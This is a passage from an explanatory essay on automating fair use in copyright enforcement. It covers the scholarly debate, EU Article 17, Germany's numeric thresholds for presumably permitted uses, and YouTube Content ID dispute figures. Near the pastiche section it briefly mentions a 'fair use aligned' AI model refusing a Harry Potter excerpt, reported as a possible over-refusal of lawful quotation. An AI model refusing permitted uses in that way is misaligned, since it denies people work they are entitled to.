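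A fair use score would be just as convenient as the photocopying guidelines were. Elkin-Koren's plan is riskier in one respect, because courts would approve the systems, whereas no public body gave the guidelines' limits legal force.

Burk's more recent example is Tony Zhou, who made video essays about film. Zhou wrote in 2017 that YouTube could take down a video even if it met the criteria for fair use. He experimented to learn what YouTube's filter, Content ID, would accept, and said the results had shaped nearly every stylistic decision on his channel. His experience shows that a filter can change what people create. But Content ID does not assess fair use, so his experience also illustrates the harm that Elkin-Koren wanted to reduce.

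Yu's most important reply is that right holders and platforms have already automated enforcement. He expected them to expand it whether or not anyone automated fair use. For most uploads, the alternative to algorithmic fair use is therefore a filter that ignores fair use, not a judge who weighs the four factors. Yu added that artists have always adapted to the law, for instance after court rulings on music sampling. He thought automated systems should be judged by whether they make worse decisions than the alternative, or make bad ones more often. He also thought that a cheap provisional answer could embolden cautious users who cannot afford a lawyer.

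Burk largely agreed about the starting point, writing that leaving fair use out of enforcement software would probably mean losing it in practice, except for the few people who could afford a long lawsuit. But he had come to doubt that a rough substitute was better than nothing, because the public and the courts might mistake it for the real doctrine.

The two positions concern partly different people. If a platform blocks every match, releasing even some of the fair uses helps the people who posted them. The danger Burk described extends to people who never upload anything, because a teacher or filmmaker could lose protection if courts adopted the software's limits. The classroom guidelines show that this can happen, but one episode is weak evidence of how likely it is.

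### Who should build and check the systems

Yu wanted his neutral supervisory body to represent all sides, and he proposed certifying different algorithms so that developers would compete on quality. If certified systems disagreed about a use, a court or the certifying body could step in. He acknowledged that auditors would need legal changes first, because trade secret law and the main US anti-hacking statute can keep them from inspecting systems.

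Elkin-Koren later argued in "Contesting Algorithms" (*Big Data & Society*, 2020) that content moderation software often optimizes for a single goal, such as removing infringing copies, without accounting for other public values such as fair use and free speech. She proposed an adversarial procedure in which a system designed around those values would challenge the dominant removal system. This would deliberately add friction to a process that platforms had made fast.

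Elkin-Koren had argued that automated removal needs an automated response, and her 2020 proposal extends that argument beyond copyright. It also changes who controls the assessment, a role she gave to right holders in 2017. An opposing system would not serve right holders' interest in removal, so the proposal responds better to Burk's point about incentives. It does less to address his other objections, because someone would still have to choose the system's training data and revise the system after a ruling like *Warhol*.

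Elkin-Koren returned to technical substitutes for legal tests in "Can Copyright Be Reduced to Privacy?" (2023), written with Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran. Some researchers had suggested using differential privacy and related techniques, which limit how much any one training item can affect a model's output, to prevent AI models from infringing copyright. Elkin-Koren and her co-authors replied that these techniques may help detect copying, but that copying is not always infringement. Copyright law is meant to encourage some uses of existing works, so a court that adopted a privacy measure as its test could forbid uses that the law allows.

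## How have filtering laws and platforms protected lawful uses since 2017?

The European Union's rules on filters protect lawful copying, though without a fair use score. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive pushes large platforms to filter uploads but forbids them to block lawful material in the process. EU copyright law has a list of exceptions for particular purposes, such as quotation and parody, rather than a general fair use doctrine, so a filter would have to recognise whether an upload falls under an exception.

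### A duty to filter and a limit on filtering

Before the directive, EU law generally did not hold platforms directly liable for their users' infringing uploads unless they had actively contributed, as Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?*, explain. Article 17 treats the platform itself as communicating the uploaded works to the public. It is therefore liable for unlicensed works unless it shows that it has:

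- made best efforts to get a licence
- made best efforts to keep a work unavailable once the right holder has supplied the information needed to identify it
- taken down material after a notice and made best efforts to keep it down

Paragraph 7 of the article limits the second duty, the one that leads to filtering. Under that paragraph, in *Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, cooperation between platforms and right holders "shall not result in" lawful uploads becoming unavailable. Users must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. The wording is stricter than the filtering duty's because it requires a result rather than best efforts.

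Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties, arguing that algorithms would block lawful speech before anyone had seen it. The court rejected the challenge on 26 April 2022 in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It agreed that Article 17 in effect obliges platforms to use automatic filters and that this limits freedom of expression. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) highlighted the court's remark that there currently appeared to be no valid alternative to these filters. But the court found the limitation justified because the directive contained enough safeguards.

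Those safeguards restrict what a filter may do. According to the CJEU's press release, the court read Article 17 as excluding measures that block lawful content at upload, and repeated that a filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful material. The law also cannot require platforms to block content if they would need an "independent assessment" to know it was unlawful.

Brieske and Peukert compared the judgment with the European Commission's guidance and an adviser's opinion to the court. They found a fairly solid consensus that no available technology could judge infringement to the standard the law requires. Filters should therefore block only manifest infringements in advance, and letting users complain afterwards does not protect other uploads enough. Platforms could identify manifest infringements from the length of the upload, how much of it matches a protected work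 and how much the user has altered that work.

Elkin-Koren wanted to give software a larger role by training it to estimate whether a use is fair. The European approach assumes that software cannot judge lawfulness and limits it to cases that require little judgment.

### Germany's numerical limits

Germany's platform liability act took effect on 1 August 2021, almost nine months before the Polish ruling. GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), a copy of the statute from Germany's music royalty society, sets out a category of "presumably permitted uses" that platforms must generally leave online until someone has decided a complaint. Under section 9, user-generated content qualifies if it meets three conditions:

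1. It contains less than half of another person's work, or of several such works. Images are exempt from this condition and may appear in full.
2. It combines this material with other content.
3. It makes only minor use of the work, or the user has flagged the use as legally permitted.

Section 10 defines minor use. The use must be non-commercial or earn only insignificant income, and it must stay within these limits for each work:

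- 15 seconds of a film or video
- 15 seconds of an audio track
- 160 characters of a text
- 125 kilobytes of a photograph or graphic

Suppose a critic posts a ten-minute film review containing a 12-second clip and earns nothing from it. A comedian posts a parody containing a 40-second clip from a two-hour film.

| Condition | 12-second clip in a review | 40-second clip in a parody |
|---|---|---|
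| Less than half of the film | Met | Met |
| Combined with other content | Met | Met |
| Minor use | Met | Not met |
| User's flag | Not needed | Needed |

The review goes online without the critic doing anything. If the filter is about to block the parody at upload, section 11 requires the platform to tell the comedian about the right holder's request, explain that the use needs a legal permission and offer a way to flag it as permitted. Once the comedian flags it, the parody goes online too. If the filter finds the clip only after the video is up, perhaps because the studio has just supplied a reference file, the video counts as presumably permitted for 48 hours even without a flag, which gives the comedian time to add one.

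In both cases the platform must inform the right holder, who can complain. An impartial person has to decide within a week, and the video normally stays up in the meantime. But the platform must block the video at once if a "trustworthy" right holder has a person review it and then declares that the presumption is wrong and that the video substantially harms the work's commercial exploitation. Right holders can also opt out of these protections for live sport and a film's first showing until the event or showing is over.

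The Act also changes platforms' incentives. Unlike a US host, a German platform does not risk liability by leaving a presumably permitted use up while a complaint is pending, and afterwards it owes damages only if it was at fault in handling the complaint. But it must pay authors for these uses. Users' associations can sue a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uses, and users who repeatedly and falsely flag uses as permitted temporarily lose the ability to flag them.

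The software measures length and proportion, the user vouches for the legal ground, and a person decides if anyone objects, so no system has to learn what a lawful use looks like. The Act therefore looks more like the hand-written program that Elkin-Koren described before turning to machine learning. That program would have checked the amount copied and read a tag the uploader supplied. The Act also partly answers Felten's objection that software lacks information about the circumstances of a use, because the platform asks the user, who has that information.

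The German Act resembles Elkin-Koren's proposal, but the two seem to have arisen separately from the same problem. Brieske and Peukert present the Act as Germany's way of carrying out Article 17, and they cite Elkin-Koren for the study of takedown requests she wrote with Bar-Ziv.

The numbers are crude. If the comedian's 40 seconds came from a one-minute advertisement, the parody would fail the first condition. A flag would not help, and the comedian would have to complain after the block even if the parody was plainly lawful. The limit for images is odder still, since file size depends partly on compression. As with the classroom photocopying guidelines, people may also come to treat 15 seconds as the most they can use. The flag is meant to allow longer extracts, but it helps only people who know their rights well enough to use it.

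### Whether platforms changed

Brieske and Peukert tested whether the Act changed the published policies of YouTube, Rumble, TikTok, Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, SoundCloud and Pinterest. They collected 514 documents from the services' German-language sites in four rounds between July and November 2021. They checked these documents for six duties, including the flagging option, the complaints procedure and the fast block for trustworthy right holders.

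A study of the German act implementing Article 17 of the CDSM Directive found few changes over time but large differences between services. Most of the changes concerned filtering, though every service except Twitter had mentioned a way for right holders to submit works for automated moderation before the act took effect. *The Impact of the German Implementation of Art. 17 CDSM Directive*, a summary of the study published by Wolters Kluwer, adds that the services referred users to "fair use" or to EU exceptions but never to the exceptions in German law. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram complied better than the smaller platforms. The summary suggests that differing national laws and uncertainty at the EU level made platforms less willing to act.

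This study covers what platforms told users in the Act's first months, not what their filters did. A platform could have changed its software without updating its help page, or the reverse. In *Mandate to overblock?*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) studied YouTube itself, comparing Germany with France, which is similar in size but implemented the directive at a different time. Their summary for Wolters Kluwer, *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*, suggests that YouTube's published figures may understate how much copyright moderation it does. But they set out to measure "possible overblocking". Establishing how many lawful videos YouTube blocked would require a legal judgment about each one.

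### Pastiche and AI output

Flagging depends on users knowing what the exceptions cover, and until recently even courts were unsure about pastiche. EU law did not define the term, and Germany added the exception to its national law only when it implemented the 2019 directive. The Court of Justice provided a definition on 14 April 2026 in Pelham II, part of a long-running dispute over a sample from a Kraftwerk track.

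The court held that pastiche is not a catch-all exception. According to Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026), the new work must evoke an existing one while being noticeably different from it. It must also use protected, characteristic elements of that work in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it, such as a tribute, a stylistic imitation or humorous criticism. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU* explains that the user need not have intended a pastiche, as long as someone who knows the original would recognise the new work as one.

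This test is difficult for a matching filter, because a pastiche and an infringing copy may both contain the same recognisable sample. But because the standard is objective, a reviewer, or perhaps a future system, can compare the two works without having to find out what the uploader intended.

*From Sampling to Generative AI* (2026) argues that the court's flexible idea of pastiche could also cover some AI outputs, subject to the "three-step test", which requires copyright exceptions to stay within special cases and not unreasonably harm right holders' interests. If so, an AI company that blocked every output resembling a protected work could block some lawful pastiches. The "fair use aligned" model made a similar error when it refused the Harry Potter excerpt, but one refusal does not show how commercial output filters generally treat quotation and parody.

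### Why US right holders have little reason to build a fair use system

US law leaves filtering largely to platforms and right holders, and the subjective good-faith test in *Lenz* gives right holders little reason to add a fair use score. Ho and colleagues describe the duty to consider fair use as weakly enforced.

A fair use score could even weaken a right holder's legal position. Suppose a studio's system rates a parody 85 percent likely to be fair, and the studio sends a takedown notice anyway. If the uploader sued, the score would be evidence that the studio did not believe its own notice. Another studio whose employee had glanced at the parody and thought it infringing would have no such record to explain. The subjective test therefore rewards a sincere but superficial review, while a company that measures fairness carefully bears the cost of the system and the risk that its records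 will be used against it.

German law is stricter about false claims of ownership. Someone who negligently claims another person's work, or a work in the public domain, must compensate the platform and the user. But this rule does not cover a genuine owner who misjudges a parody, which is the kind of mistake at issue in *Lenz*.

YouTube sometimes asks people who request a removal to confirm that they have considered fair use or a similar exception, according to its transparency report for July to December 2023. If they don't answer adequately, YouTube leaves the video up. This happened with 0.42 percent of requests made through the public web form and 0.06 percent of those made through each of two more restricted tools.

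Those rates are far below the 7.3 percent of requests in which Urban and colleagues saw signs of fair use. The comparison is rough, because they counted possible fair uses in a sample drawn mostly from web search, but it suggests that YouTube intervenes only in the more obvious cases. The company writes that it cannot make decisions requiring "a detailed factual or legal assessment", because "we are not a court of law". This explanation concerns the company's role and leaves open whether software could estimate fair use.

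### What the dispute figures measure

Most copyright claims on YouTube never go through a takedown notice. Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to official YouTube figures reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 right holders used the system that year, but they accounted for 99.48 percent of all copyright actions on the site. In more than 90 percent of claims, they chose to take advertising revenue. The videos therefore usually stay up, which gives some support to Sag's view that automated enforcement might make platforms more hospitable to certain kinds of user content. But if the use was fair, the right holder is collecting money from a video that needed no licence.

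Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the Content ID claims made in 2025, or 0.51 percent, and won 67.42 percent of those disputes. In the first half of 2021, they won 60 percent, according to the EFF. The low dispute rate does not show that Content ID is nearly always right, nor does the high success rate show that it is usually wrong.

A dispute can succeed without anyone finding that the use was lawful. The claimant, not YouTube, reviews the dispute first, and the uploader wins if the claimant releases the claim or does not respond within 30 days. Some claimants may decide that a small video is not worth the trouble. Disputes can also concern licences or ownership rather than fair use. In one case YouTube describes, a news channel uploaded NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels, including NASA's own.

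Uploaders also have reasons not to dispute a wrong claim. Someone who posts a home video and earns nothing from it loses little when a record company runs advertisements on it. YouTube warns uploaders of likely claims before they publish, so some will remove a lawful clip rather than defend it. The risk increases as a dispute goes on. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, a claimant who rejects an appeal can file a formal removal request, which can take the video down and put a copyright strike on the uploader's channel.

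According to the 2023 report, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes over claims made in those six months, and uploaders appealed only 6 percent of the rejections. More than half of all appeals succeeded, counting those from uploaders who had skipped the initial dispute. Uploaders who appealed probably had better cases than those who gave up, so the success rate of appeals does not show how many of the abandoned disputes were justified.

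In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9 percent of removals made through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. YouTube attributes such differences to abuse of the web form, which anyone can use, whereas only approved right holders can use Content ID. That probably explains part of the gap, but uploaders also have more to gain from contesting a removal than from contesting a claim that leaves the video up.

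In 2025, uploaders won disputes over about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of the undisputed claims were also wrong, that would add about 25 million. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) likewise argues that there are probably more false positives than the reported figures imply, because filters cannot yet meaningfully account for copyright exceptions.

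Independent tests can find filtering errors that uploaders never dispute. For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode to test how accurately Content ID treated different types of copyrighted work. They judged the underlying technology to be advanced. But testing whether the system recognises a work cannot show whether it leaves fair uses alone. To test that, researchers would also need uploads that lawyers had assessed for fair use.

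Court rulings are unlikely to provide many new examples for the kind of learning system that Elkin-Koren proposed. In 2025, only 10,698 Content ID claims reached the stage at which YouTube reinstates the video unless the claimant sues, and fewer than 1 percent of those led to a lawsuit. At most, about 100 of the year's 2.5 billion claims could have led to a ruling on fair use.
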